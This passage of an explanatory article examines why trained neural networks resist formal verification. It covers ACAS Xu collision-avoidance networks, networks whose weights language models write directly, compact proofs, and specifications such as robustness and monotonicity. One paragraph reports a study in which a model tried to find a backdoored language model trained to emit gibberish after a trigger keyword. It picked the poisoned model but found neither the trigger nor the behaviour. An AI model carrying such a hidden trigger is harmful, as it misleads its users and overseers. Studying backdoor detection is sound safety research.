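# Why trained neural networks are hard to verify against physical laws, engineering practice and legal standards

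## What does it mean to verify a program, and what is missing when the program is learned?

Software verification means showing that a program meets its requirements. Engineers have verified hand-written programs for aircraft, railway signals and medical devices for decades, relying on the fact that somebody can point to the lines of code that carry out each requirement. A neural network is also a program, but it computes its answers from thousands or billions of numbers that an optimisation procedure has fitted to data, and none of those numbers corresponds to a requirement. Banks, carmakers and aircraft designers still want to use networks where a wrong answer can lose money or kill people, so they need other ways to show that a network obeys the rules that apply to it.

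### A rule that a reader can check

Suppose that a bank refuses a loan whenever the applicant's debt payments exceed 40% of income. A programmer can write the rule in one line:

`approve = (payments <= 0.40 * income)`

The bank's rule is a specification, a precise statement of which outputs are acceptable for which inputs, and the line of code that runs is an implementation. The bank may also want a higher income never to turn an approval into a refusal when payments are unchanged. Nobody typed this requirement into the program, but the line of code is enough to prove it. If the program approves an applicant, payments are at most 0.40 times income. Raising the income raises that limit while payments stay the same, so the program approves again. This proof covers every possible pair of incomes, including incomes that no applicant has ever had, whereas ten million test cases would cover only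 ten million pairs.

Suppose a second programmer adds a line that refuses anyone with a monthly income above 20,000, believing that such applications are often fraudulent. The proof then fails at that line. When a proof about a written program fails, the reader can usually see from the failure what to repair.

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system meets a specification on every input in a stated set. Because such proofs are long and tedious, people leave most of the work to a verifier, a program that tries to prove a property or find a counterexample, which is an input that violates it. A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if, given enough time, it proves every true one. Neither quality is worth much alone, since a tool that always answers "unknown" is sound and one that always answers "proved" is complete. In safety work soundness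 comes first, because a false "proved" is worse than no answer, while an incomplete verifier only fails to prove some properties that hold.

### What a network is

Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, defines a network as a stack of layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of its input numbers x, adds a constant to each sum, and applies a simple function f to the results, giving f(Ax + b). The entries of the matrix A and the constants b are the network's weights. In the networks that verifiers most often handle, f is ReLU (rectified linear unit), defined as ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Without that step, any stack of layers would reduce to one weighted sum plus a constant. Each weighted sum together with its ReLU is a neuron, and the neurons between input and output are hidden neurons.

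Bollig sets two tiny networks side by side. Both take two numbers, x₁ and x₂, feed them to three hidden neurons, and combine the results into one output. One of them has the hidden neurons ReLU(x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₂) and ReLU(−x₂), and its output adds the first two and subtracts the last. Because ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂) is just x₂, the output is max(x₁ − x₂, 0) + x₂, which is the larger of the two inputs. School algebra is enough to read it. The other network has the same shape and different weights:

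- h₁ = ReLU(0.33·x₁ + 0.20·x₂)
- h₂ = ReLU(−0.10·x₁ + 1.13·x₂)
- h₃ = ReLU(1.03·x₁ − 1.03·x₂)
- output = 0.24·h₁ + 0.84·h₂ + 0.97·h₃ + 0.07

The network returns 3.049 for the inputs (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9), and 92.79 for (4, 93). It seems to roughly approximate the maximum of its inputs, but Bollig remarks that exactly what it computes is less clear.

The loan property shows what is missing when the program is learned. Here x₁ is income and x₂ is savings, both in thousands, the output is a credit score, and the bank approves every score of at least 92.79. An applicant with an income of 4 and savings of 93 scores 92.7904 and gets the loan. With an income of 5, the same applicant scores 92.7856 and is refused. The true maximum of two numbers never falls when one of them rises, so the error comes from the network's approximation of the maximum, but no single weight causes it. At these inputs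 h₃ is zero, so income affects the output only through h₁ and h₂. Each extra unit of income adds 0.24 × 0.33 = 0.0792 through h₁ and subtracts 0.84 × 0.10 = 0.0840 through h₂, a net change of −0.0048. When income slightly exceeds savings, h₃ is also active, and an extra unit of income raises the score by almost one point.

A neural network's output depends on which of its neurons are active, so a proof has to cover every combination that can occur. Three hidden neurons allow at most eight combinations, few enough to check by hand. Three hundred hidden neurons, a small network by present standards, allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 91 digits.

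Training sets a network's weights automatically, starting from random values. The procedure runs the network on examples with known answers, and a loss function combines the errors into a single number. The procedure then computes the gradient, which shows the direction to change each weight to reduce the loss, and moves every weight a small step in that direction. Repeating this thousands or millions of times reduces the total or average error on the examples. Training takes no account of the rule that a higher income must not hurt the applicant unless someone builds it into the loss or the architecture. Otherwise, the network follows the rule only to the extent that the examples happen to push it that way.

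### The case of ACAS X

Much of the research on verifying networks grew out of one application, a family of aircraft collision-avoidance systems called ACAS X. Its predecessor, TCAS, became compulsory in the United States after two aircraft collided over Cerritos, California, in 1986. TCAS extrapolates both flight paths in straight lines, estimates when and how closely the aircraft will pass, and applies many hand-written rules to tell the pilot to climb, descend or hold a vertical rate. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes how those rules failed over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002. TCAS told one crew to climb and the other to descend. The first crew instead followed a controller's instruction to descend, and the rules did not let TCAS reverse the other crew's advice in time. Engineers later patched that case,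 but the rules still depended on pilots behaving predictably.

ACAS X replaces the rules with a table of numbers. Its designers model an encounter as a Markov decision process, which consists of states (the positions and speeds of the two aircraft), actions (the possible advisories), probabilities of moving between states, and penalties. A near collision carries a large penalty, an alert carries a small one, and reversing an earlier advisory is also penalized. Dynamic programming then finds the advisories with the lowest total penalty by working backwards. At the moment when a collision would happen, the penalty for every state is known. One step earlier, the total penalty for an advisory is its immediate penalty plus the average total penalty of the states it may lead to, weighted by their likelihood. The computer keeps the advisory with the lowest total for each state and steps back again,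 until the table is full. For the 2012 system, which gave only vertical advice, Kochenderfer and colleagues needed about ten minutes on a desktop computer and 300 MB of memory.

Such a table is long but can be inspected. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) worked out the positions and speeds at which following a given advisory keeps the aircraft apart, and proved these regions correct with a theorem prover. They then compared the advice at all 648.6 billion grid points of one version with those regions. Assuming a pilot who reacts after three seconds, the advice at 97.7% of the points was either safe or could not be replaced by a safe alternative. At the remaining 2.3%, another advisory would have been provably safer. Some of these are false alarms, because the model is limited to straight flight and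 leaves out the corrections that ACAS X would issue a few seconds later. But one counterexample came from inaccurate timing estimates in the table, which the developers then began to improve.

The table's size is a problem. ACAS Xu, the version for uncrewed aircraft, also advises on turns. Its table is indexed by seven quantities: the distance to the other aircraft, its bearing and heading, both speeds, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. For each combination, the table scores five options, which are weak or strong turns to either side and "clear of conflict". Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, report that the full table took hundreds of gigabytes. After the designers thinned it out by a factor of 180, it still held 600 million numbers and needed more than 2 GB, while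 older certified avionics could take perhaps 120 MB. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, report that the latest variants of one flight management computer have 512 MB of memory, which is still too little.

Julian and colleagues therefore trained a network to reproduce the scores, which reduced the storage to 2.4 MB. When trained with ordinary squared error, the network reproduced the table's turn advisories in only 72–74% of cases, because the best and second-best advisories often have nearly equal scores and a small error can swap them. A loss function that penalized such swaps more heavily raised this to 90–94%. The single large network was also fifty times slower than a table lookup, so they trained 45 small ones, each for one combination of previous advisory and time to loss of vertical separation. The versions that most researchers use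 have six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons each, which gives the figure of three hundred above.

On average, the compression worked. In 10 million simulated encounters, the final set of networks had a near-collision probability of 1.451 in 10,000, against 1.472 for the table, though it reversed its advice slightly more often. The results look much worse when compared state by state, as Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) did for five of the small networks in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*. The networks agreed with the tables in 92–99% of states where the table's advice was "clear of conflict", but in only 57–70% of states where it was to turn. Some of this disagreement may be due to a difference in tables, since theirs has nearly 90 million states for each previous advisory, while the one that Julian and colleagues describe has 120 million in all. Even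 so, the errors are concentrated in the states where they matter most, and an average over all states hides them.

Boniol and colleagues also weakened the original reason for using a network by storing each table's advisories exactly, as a graph of yes-or-no tests, in under 3 MB. The graph leaves out the scores that the system needs when several aircraft approach at once. The networks are a research proposal, and ACAS X itself runs on tables. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/343* (2025) amended Europe's rules on airborne collision avoidance, and according to AIN's *KDCA Crash Places Spotlight on Collision Avoidance* (2026), ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, is approved for European airspace but not yet in service. One manufacturer plans to certify ACAS Xu in 2027. The networks remain useful to researchers because they are small and public, they do an important job, and, unusually,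 a table gives the right answer for each state on its grid.

### Four gaps

People expect networks to meet physical, engineering, legal and social requirements. Physical requirements follow from the laws of nature. For example, a predicted flight path must not have an aircraft change direction instantly. Engineering requirements are levels of performance or ways of working that a profession has agreed on, such as the aviation industry's standards for airborne software. Legal requirements are binding rules set by legislatures, regulators or courts, such as the ban in many countries on using an applicant's race in lending decisions. Social requirements are expectations that people hold whether or not any law backs them, for example that a bank should treat similar applicants alike.

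For all of them, a trained network falls short of the one-line loan program in four ways. One is that its weights are unreadable. As the credit score example above showed, the weights together determine the network's behaviour, but no part of that behaviour is located in any single weight.

Often the specification is missing as well. ACAS Xu has its table, but a network that recognises animals in photographs has no equivalent, and Bollig points out that anyone who could write down exactly which pictures show a dog would probably not need the network. People can write down only narrower requirements, for instance that a slight change to a picture should not change the answer.

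Proving properties of a trained network can also take a lot of computation. A network carries out a fixed sequence of arithmetic steps, so in principle a verifier can analyze it like any other program, and researchers have proved properties of the ACAS Xu networks. But the number of cases to check can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, and most networks in commercial use are far larger than the ACAS Xu networks.

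The last gap is between the mathematical model and the deployed system. Bollig's definition uses exact arithmetic, whereas an aircraft computer rounds its results. The outcome of an encounter between aircraft also depends on more than the network, including noisy sensors, the aircraft's motion and another pilot who may do anything. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, complain that most work on these networks proves properties of the network alone, although the system's purpose is to keep two aircraft from colliding.

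## Is it the network or the training that makes the weights unreadable?

People call a network opaque for two reasons. Its owner may keep the weights secret, so that outsiders can only send inputs and watch the outputs. Or everybody may have the weights and still be unable to say what they compute. The owner can end the secrecy by releasing the weights, and whether auditors may demand them is a question of law. Releasing the weights doesn't make them readable, because the difficulty lies in their structure. The ACAS Xu networks, for example, are public, yet nobody checks them by reading their weights.

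### Full access, little understanding

Language models are useful for testing whether weights can be read, because they can take in a hundred thousand numbers at once. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 every weight of several small image classifiers as plain text, about 125,000 numbers each, with no calculator and no way to run the network. One classifier sorted satellite photographs into six kinds of land cover and was right on 99.57% of test images. Claude concluded, with 70% confidence, that it recognised animals, and labelled the output for trees "frog". Its arithmetic on individual layers was often good. For example, it worked out from stored averages in another network that training had stopped after about three steps. But by its own account it read the first and last layers closely and only sampled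 the middle. Most of these tests ran once, and Ahmed concedes that following 125,000 weights by hand in one reply may be beyond any reader.

Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) at the Alan Turing Institute set a harder task in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the weights of two language models with 190 million parameters each and told it that one was poisoned. The poisoned model had been trained to write gibberish after a certain keyword. Astra could read the files but not run code. It picked the right model in 10 of 10 runs when the poisoned examples were spread throughout training, and in 7 of 10, hardly better than guessing, when they came only at the end. It never found the keyword or described the behaviour, so an auditor in the same position would know which model to distrust but not what it does.

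### How training loses track of requirements

The weights are unreadable because of how training changes them. The loss combines the errors on many examples, so an example about young applicants and an example about large debts can affect the same weight in the same step, and only the sum of their effects is kept. No record remains of which example, let alone which requirement, changed the weight. The effects of each requirement are therefore spread across many weights and mixed with the effects of other requirements. In the credit-score network above, h₁ and h₂ both respond to income and savings, so neither represents income alone.

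The same entanglement makes repairs difficult. In *WeightBench*, a benchmark of language models that read, repair and write weights, Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026) report that the models could not patch a fault precisely enough to avoid severe damage elsewhere in the network. A more capable model might do less damage, so this is only weak evidence about the networks themselves.

The training data also don't determine a single set of weights. If two neurons in a layer swap places, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, the network computes the same function. A layer of 50 neurons has about 3 × 10⁶⁴ such orderings. Doubling the weights into a ReLU neuron and halving the weights out of it doesn't change the function either. Those differences are harmless, but training runs can also differ in substance. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance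 via Mechanistic Interpretability* that networks with similar training and performance may have learned significantly different weights. An engineer who has worked out how one network functions may therefore have to start again after retraining it.

### Filling the same network without training

If training makes the weights unreadable, a network whose weights were set without training should be readable. People have built such networks for decades by compiling rules into weights. Tracr, a compiler from 2023, translates programs in a small specialized language into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind language models. It was designed to produce networks with known mechanisms, so that researchers could test methods for reading trained networks.

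In November 2026, researchers at MIT reported that Astra could do something similar from a description in ordinary language, which they named weight-space programming. Goworek and colleagues repeated the experiment with a miniature version of the video game Breakout. Astra wrote a network of 20,486 weights in a single reply, with only 815 of them nonzero. A network of the same architecture that had learned by trial and error used nearly all its weights. Two language models, working separately and not allowed to run the written network, then translated it into Python. Both translations chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states the team tested. Lehmann (2026), in *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*, calls such networks "programs in network form".

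Agreement on 49,189 states is still test evidence rather than proof. In *Spec2Weights*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) went on to proofs, using 15 networks that were each built in one session with a language model. In each session, the model received a rule in plain language and a fixed architecture, and wrote a short Python program that set every weight without data or training. The tasks included 8-bit arithmetic, Roman numerals, Sudoku, recognising check in chess and finding the weekday of a date.

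Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved 12 of the 15 exact on every input of a stated domain, using about a minute of computing or less for each. One of the twelve, the weekday network, first needed a repair because it contained a 4 where a 5 belonged, which put every date off by one day. Changing that constant fixed it, much as a programmer would fix the loan program. Of the remaining three, a tax calculator came within a proven margin of the right answer. The other two, a decoder for noisy signals and a motion detector, have tasks with no exact answer, and they performed almost exactly as well as the best statistical rule.

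One of the twelve checks 16-digit card numbers by the Luhn formula, which catches typing errors. The formula doubles every other digit, adds the two digits of any result above nine, sums everything, and accepts the number if the total s is a multiple of ten. The network has 31,298 weights, and more than 21,000 of them are not zero, so few would call it sparse. It is legible for another reason: all the hidden neurons it uses form the same weighted sum, which is s, and subtract different constants. Three such neurons are enough to test for a single total. For example,

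ReLU(s − 9) − 2·ReLU(s − 10) + ReLU(s − 11)

equals 1 when s is 10 and 0 when s is any other whole number.

The same regularity makes the proof short. Sixteen digits contribute at most 9 each, so s can take only 145 values, from 0 to 144. The proof program adds one digit at a time and keeps a list of the distinct internal states the network can reach. It found 145 states and so covered all 10¹⁶ possible numbers in a tenth of a second. Trying the numbers one by one, at a billion per second, would take almost four months. If the hidden neurons all formed different sums, the states would not merge in this way, and the list could grow up to tenfold with each digit.

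Proofs also revealed limits that tests had missed. A network of 177 weights for finding shortest paths passed every test on maps of up to 200 points. The proof showed that it is exact up to a distance of 4,096 and wrong beyond that. On a chain of links of length 5, it first failed at the 820th link, as expected from the proof. In another experiment, the team altered single weights in four of the networks. Testing with 20,000 random inputs missed 42 of the 567 alterations that made a network wrong on at least one input.

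The tax calculator has 161 weights and covers the 2024 United States federal schedule for single and joint filers with incomes up to $2 million. Its answer is provably within $1.90 of the true tax for every income in that range. Almost all of that margin allows for rounding in 32-bit arithmetic; in exact arithmetic, the error is at most about two cents.

Because a language model might have memorised a Luhn network, Bhattacharjee and colleagues generated 30 new rules at random: ten checksum schemes, ten routing tables for network traffic, five tax schedules and five invented calendars. Thirty fresh sessions of Claude Opus 5.5 each wrote one network without being allowed to run it, and only the first attempt counted. Twenty-five networks were provably exact. None of the five tax networks was exact to the cent, but all were within 11 cents of the right answer at every whole dollar, well within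 the one-dollar tolerance the team had set beforehand. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller open model, passed on 23 of the 30 rules, and on 25 when it had more time to think and could run its code. The result is weak evidence of how a model would do with an unfamiliar kind of rule, because the rules were new but their types were familiar, and the instructions mentioned "a per-digit table", which hinted at a construction.

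### What examples cannot teach

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also trained networks on examples for ten of the tasks, using the same architectures or versions four times as wide, and tuned the training settings for each. They note that the comparison is uneven because the language model was given the rule, while the trained networks had only examples.

| Task | Written network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
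| Luhn check, 10 million examples | 100% | 49–51% (guessing: 50%) |
| Weekday, in centuries absent from training | 100% | 7–15% (guessing: 14%) |
| Maze distances on a 30 × 30 grid, after training on grids up to 10 × 10 | 100% | under 0.2% |
| Check in chess, 20,000 examples | 100% | 89% |
| Routing, 3,000 examples | 100% | 98% |
| Sudoku validity | 100% | 100% |

Because of the Sudoku result, the team withdrew its earlier claim that training could not find that rule. Researchers using ALTA, a compiler like Tracr that also handles loops, had already found cases where weights can express a solution that training does not find. Bhattacharjee and colleagues offer a mathematical reason for two kinds of failure.

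One reason is missing data. The gradient for a first-layer weight is its input times an error signal. If that input is zero in every training example, so is the gradient, and the weight keeps its random starting value, apart from any shrinkage the training method applies regardless of the data. The weekday network has separate inputs for the leading digits of the year. Training on dates from 1900 to 2099 never switches on the inputs for other centuries, and more dates from those two centuries would not help. Feeding in the century as a single number, which is always active, did not help either, and accuracy on the other centuries was below 3%.

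The second part of the theorem holds for any learner, neural or not. Suppose two tax schedules agree up to an income of K and their rates differ by Δr above it. Examples with incomes below K are identical under both schedules, so the learner gives the same answer under both. At an income x above K, that answer must be wrong by at least ½·|Δr|·(x − K) for one of them. If the rates differ by two percentage points above $500,000, the correct taxes at $1.5 million are $20,000 apart, and any answer misses one of them by at least $10,000. Similarly, if a legal or engineering rule concerns situations that never appear in the data, no amount of the same data will teach the network that rule.

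The other theorem explains why plentiful data may not help with a checksum. If the digits are random, knowing any 15 of the 16 leaves the chance that the card number is valid at one in ten, because the last digit still decides. Training usually improves a network by finding rough partial patterns first, and here there are none. Bhattacharjee and colleagues consider the whole family of checksums that double different sets of positions. The correlation between two of these rules shrinks by a factor of five for every position in which they differ. The gradient is therefore nearly the same whichever rule produced the labels, so it barely points towards the right one. The theorem covers the family as a whole, with uniformly random digits, so the failure on Luhn is consistent with it but does not strictly follow from it.

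### How far the lesson reaches

A hand-written Luhn network and a trained one can have identical architectures, but only the hand-written one comes with a short proof. Layers of weighted sums and ReLUs can be readable, but they become unreadable when an optimisation procedure sets their weights and nothing in that procedure favours a readable arrangement.

A training procedure can favour readable weights. Hara and Watanabe (2026), in *Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse*, trained networks with at most 12 hidden nodes to recognise relations such as "has a father" in family trees or "reachable within four steps" in graphs. During training, switches turn off connections and a pruning step removes parts the network doesn't need. A second program then extracts a logical formula from the weights and tries to prove it equivalent to the intended one. On the ten main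 tasks, it succeeded in 74 of 100 attempts. These proofs hold for family trees and graphs of every finite size, assuming exact arithmetic. Of ten networks trained on the relation "is a sister of", six made no errors on the held-out data, but the program could prove only one of them correct.

All these proofs depend on someone already having the right formula. Hara and Watanabe's checker contains the target, and the language models in *Spec2Weights* started from a complete written rule. Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that "for a stand-alone rule, the program itself is simpler." They see a use for written networks where the hardware runs only networks, or where one model has to combine learned parts with exact ones, but neither applies to a bank with a one-line lending rule.

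The method does badly on the tasks for which people really want networks, because those tasks lack such a rule. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to write a classifier for handwritten digits without seeing any images, and it averaged 50% accuracy over three attempts. Comparing each image with the average picture of each digit gives 82%. Training a network of the same architecture gives 97%, but nobody can read the resulting weights.

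### Does understanding a trained network shorten the proof?

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out, from the weights and internal signals of a trained network, what algorithm it has learned. If it succeeds, a proof might follow the algorithm instead of checking cases one by one. Gross and colleagues were the first to apply this idea, producing what they call compact proofs. They trained 151 transformers from different random starts to name the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each network was tiny, with a single layer and, going by the dimensions given, 8,320 weights. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of inputs.

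All 151 networks had learned the same method. A transformer gives each number in its input a share of attention and produces its output from a blend weighted by those shares. In these networks, raising a number by one multiplied its share by about 3.4, so the largest number dominated the blend, and each network copied it to the output.

Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies that used this explanation to varying degrees. Each yields a guaranteed minimum accuracy, based on the worst case for any part of the network the strategy leaves unexplained. Running a network on all 16.8 million inputs takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations and gives its exact accuracy, 99.92%. A proof that uses only the network's division into parts, and the fact that the order of the numbers hardly matters, needs about 2²⁵ operations, four million times fewer, and guarantees 95.3%. A proof that uses the whole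 explanation needs about 2²¹ operations but guarantees only 70%. Some of the other strategies that need few operations guarantee almost no accuracy.

The networks are equally accurate throughout, but the proof guarantees less of that accuracy because the explanation is not quite true of them. In the matrix that governs attention, the pattern "larger numbers get more attention" is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest pattern, but the weaker patterns still have some effect. That matrix is a product of four others. If the proof simplifies each of the four and then assumes that the leftover errors combine in the worst possible way, the error bound is orders of magnitude above the actual error, and the guarantee is worthless. Gross and colleagues studied networks with one layer, but they suspect that for many networks there is no short explanation of why such errors don't build up from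 layer to layer. If they are right, the difficulty gets worse with depth.

The trade-off can also be used to test explanations of what networks do. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for this purpose, because a short proof based on an explanation should give a tight guarantee if the explanation is precise and accurate, but not if it is merely plausible.

More recent work uses proof to check the explanation itself. Researchers often explain a behaviour by a circuit, a small part of the network that supposedly produces it. To test a circuit, they hold everything outside it at fixed values and see whether the output stays about the same on sample inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace the samples with a proof. They join the full network and the circuit into one larger network that feeds the same image to both. A verifier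 must prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a set tolerance, for any image within a small distance of the given ones. Starting from the whole network, their algorithm removes one component at a time and keeps each removal only if the verifier can still prove this.

Most circuits found by the usual sampling method failed this stricter check. Depending on the network, between 9.5% and 46.5% of them stayed faithful throughout the small regions around their images. The new method guarantees that all its circuits do, but it took 3 to 50 minutes per circuit, compared with less than a second for sampling. The network with the fewest weights, which reads handwritten digits, had 31 neurons and 10,479 weights. The other three were image networks with 8 to 72 filters (small pattern detectors that slide across the image). The largest of these, for German traffic signs, has about 273,000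 weights, based on the layer sizes given.

The circuits were also not very compact. For a stricter version of the guarantee, Hadad and colleagues let the components outside the circuit take any values that nearby images could produce. On a network that sorts photographs into ten classes, the average circuit then kept about 66 of the 72 filters to cover just three images of one class. The algorithm does not always find the smallest possible circuit, but the result is consistent with functions being spread over nearly the whole network. The proof also compares the circuit only with the original network, so a circuit that reproduces the network's wrong answer still passes.

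## What should be proved when nobody can write the task down?

A verifier needs a specification, but people mostly train networks for tasks that lack one. For example, a car's camera system may be required to detect every pedestrian. A camera image is a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. To state the requirement formally, someone would have to define which grids show a pedestrian, including people in fog, in wheelchairs and half hidden by parked vans, and nobody has done so.

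*Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* (Seshia, Desai and colleagues) argues that a formal specification is very hard to write, and may be impossible, for any task that imitates human perception. It surveys the properties that researchers can state. Some restrict the network's answer for a single input. Others compare its answers for two inputs, for example by requiring a car detector to give the same answer when the car moves to another part of the picture. Statistical properties, including many definitions of fairness, concern probabilities over a population. System-level properties describe the machine that contains the network. Apart from the system-level ones, these properties are mostly substitutes for a full specification, precise statements that a good network should satisfy but that a bad network may satisfy too.

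### What the substitutes leave out

Local robustness is the substitute that researchers have studied most. It requires that a network's answer stay the same for all inputs within a small distance of a given input:

for all x′: if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, then f(x′) = f(x)

Here x is a particular input, such as a stored photograph, and ‖x − x′‖ measures how far x′ is from x, often by the largest change to any one pixel value. A typical ε for small colour photographs is 1/255, which lets every colour value move one step on its 0 to 255 scale. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, trace the interest in this property to the discovery that changes too small to see could change the answers of even the most accurate image networks. The formula is popular because it works for any classifier and doesn't require anyone to define what the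 picture shows.

For the same reason, a network can be robust and wrong. One that refuses every applicant, for example, is robust at every input. The credit-score network from the beginning refuses an applicant with an income of 5 and savings of 93 (both in thousands), because it gives a score of 92.7856 and approval requires 92.79. The bank should have approved, since the larger of the two numbers is 93. Now let income and savings each vary by up to 0.004, or four units of currency. Near this applicant, the score rises by 0.9972 per unit of savings and falls by 0.0048 per unit of income, so it can gain at most 0.004 × 1.002, or about 0.0040. Approval would require a gain of 0.0044, so the refusal is provably robust even though it is wrong.

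A local proof also covers only the neighbourhood of one input. Ideally, a specification would cover every input the network will receive in service, but Cordeiro and colleagues point out that in most cases nobody has defined that set mathematically. Researchers approximate it with small regions around stored examples, and a new camera image may lie in none of them. Requiring the answer to stay constant around every possible input fails as well, because a chain of tiny changes connects any photograph to any other, so the classifier would have to give every photograph the same answer. Global definitions of robustness therefore have to let the answer change somewhere, for instance only where the network's confidence is low.

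Monotonicity, the loan requirement that more income must never hurt, has the form

for all x₁, x₂: if x₁ ⪯ x₂, then f(x₁) ≤ f(x₂)

where x₁ ⪯ x₂ means that the second applicant is at least as well off in every respect that counts. This covers all applicants, and it states something that the bank actually wants. But it fixes only the direction of the answer. A network that adds a million to every score is as monotonic as before and approves everyone. Monotonicity is also harder to check than a limit on one output, because no single run can violate it. The verifier has to compare two runs of the same network. Seshia and colleagues class such requirements as hyperproperties, meaning properties of sets of runs.

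If there is a reference to compare the network with, such as the ACAS Xu table or the original version of a compressed network, a verifier can try to prove that the two agree to within a tolerance. This comes closest to a full specification, but a network that matches the reference will also reproduce its errors. Jeannin and colleagues found states where an alternative was provably safer than the advice in an ACAS X table, and a network that copied the table perfectly would give the same advice. A table also gives answers only at its grid points, so somebody must decide what counts as correct between them.

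Writing limits on a network's outputs takes only a little expert knowledge. The engineers who designed the collision-avoidance software wrote several for the ACAS Xu networks. One requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below 1,500 when the intruder is at least 55,947.691 feet (about 17 km) away and much slower than the user's aircraft. The lowest-scoring action becomes the advice, so a network that meets this limit could still advise a turn. Another property forbids "clear of conflict" when the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, but it allows any of the four turns, including a bad one.

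### Do verifiers only prove what is easy to state?

A sceptic can object that researchers chose these properties for convenience, and some researchers largely agree. *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025) states that work on verification remains centred on robustness, partly because functional specifications for images and text are often impractical.

The yearly competition for network verifiers covers a more mixed set of properties. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list 3,618 questions about 553 networks, grouped into 30 benchmarks. Five image benchmarks contribute 663 questions about small changes to pixels. The networks in one of them classify only about 60% of ordinary test pictures correctly, so they would still be wrong on about four in ten even if every robustness proof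 succeeded. Other benchmarks go beyond robustness. In one, the verifier must bound how badly a network's proposed settings for a power grid violate power balance, line capacity and voltage limits. Another, from the aerospace company Collins, includes monotonicity and required output ranges for networks that estimate the remaining life of aircraft parts.

Part of the bias came from the language in which people pose the questions. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, explain that version 1.0 of the field's standard format allowed one network with one input and one output. To ask about monotonicity, users had to merge two copies of a network into a single file, so the file they verified was no longer the file they deployed. Version 2.0 lets a question refer to several networks, to two copies of the same one, or to the signals in hidden layers. Its authors also defined exactly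 what each question means and checked the definitions in a proof assistant. Apart from a line that gives the version, the loan requirement now looks like this:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X float32 [2])
  (declare-output Y float32 [1]))
(declare-network f-copy
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input V float32 [2])
  (declare-output W float32 [1]))
(assert (>= V[0] X[0]))
(assert (== V[1] X[1]))
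(assert (< W[0] Y[0]))
```

The last three lines describe a counterexample, which is a pair of applicants with equal savings where the second has at least as much income but a lower score. If the verifier shows that no such pair exists, the requirement holds. For the credit-score network it would find one, such as incomes of 4 and 5 with savings of 93. In 2026 every benchmark in the competition's regular track also came in the new format, and a new set of 50 questions covers monotonicity in ACAS Xu networks.

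Two languages, CAISAR and Vehicle, are more ambitious and let engineers write specifications in their own terms. A network usually receives rescaled inputs, so a limit of 55,947.691 feet becomes a small number that no pilot would recognise, and somebody has to make the conversion correctly. CAISAR, the platform of Alberti and colleagues, includes the conversion in the specification and translates the result for nine verification tools. Vehicle (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2024) translates one specification into forms for training the network, verifying it, and a larger proof about the program around it.

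A property that can be stated may still be hard to prove. With CAISAR, one verifier proved six of ten ACAS Xu properties when they were written in rescaled numbers. When the properties included the conversion from real units, it proved only two and ran out of time on the others. Alberti and colleagues also asked whether the outputs of two networks ever differ by more than 0.125, and every tool they tried timed out. The objection is now weaker as a complaint about languages, but simple properties are still easier to prove. None of these languages, however expressive, supplies a definition of what a pedestrian looks like.

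### Specify the car instead of the camera

Nobody can define a pedestrian in pixels, but a collision is easy to define in metres. The main way around the missing specification is therefore to specify the whole system. For an automatic braking system, Seshia and colleagues write

G [car moving ⇒ dist(car, obstacle) > Δ]

where G means "at all times" and Δ is a minimum safe distance. The formula does not mention the network at all.

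In simple cases, the requirement on the system yields an exact requirement for the network. Daggitt and colleagues give the example of a car on a straight road six metres wide in a cross-wind. The wind changes by at most 1 per time step, and the position sensor is off by at most 0.25 metres. The car must never leave the road. At each step, a network receives the current sensor reading s₁ and the previous one s₀, and outputs a change of sideways velocity, c. In their model, the car's next distance from the centre line works out as

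p₂ = (c + 2s₁ − s₀) − 2e₁ + e₀ + d

where e₁ and e₀ are the two sensor errors and d is the change in the wind. The errors contribute at most 0.5 and 0.25, and the wind at most 1. The edge of the road is 3 metres from the centre, which leaves 1.25 for the part that the network controls. So the car stays on the road if |c + 2s₁ − s₀| < 1.25 for all readings up to 3.25 metres from the centre. A verifier can check this condition on the network alone. Daggitt and colleagues did so for a network with three layers, and a proof assistant checked the rest of the argument.

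Most vehicles need more than algebra. Engineers describe the controlled machine, which they call the plant, by a differential equation

dx/dt = f(x, u(x))

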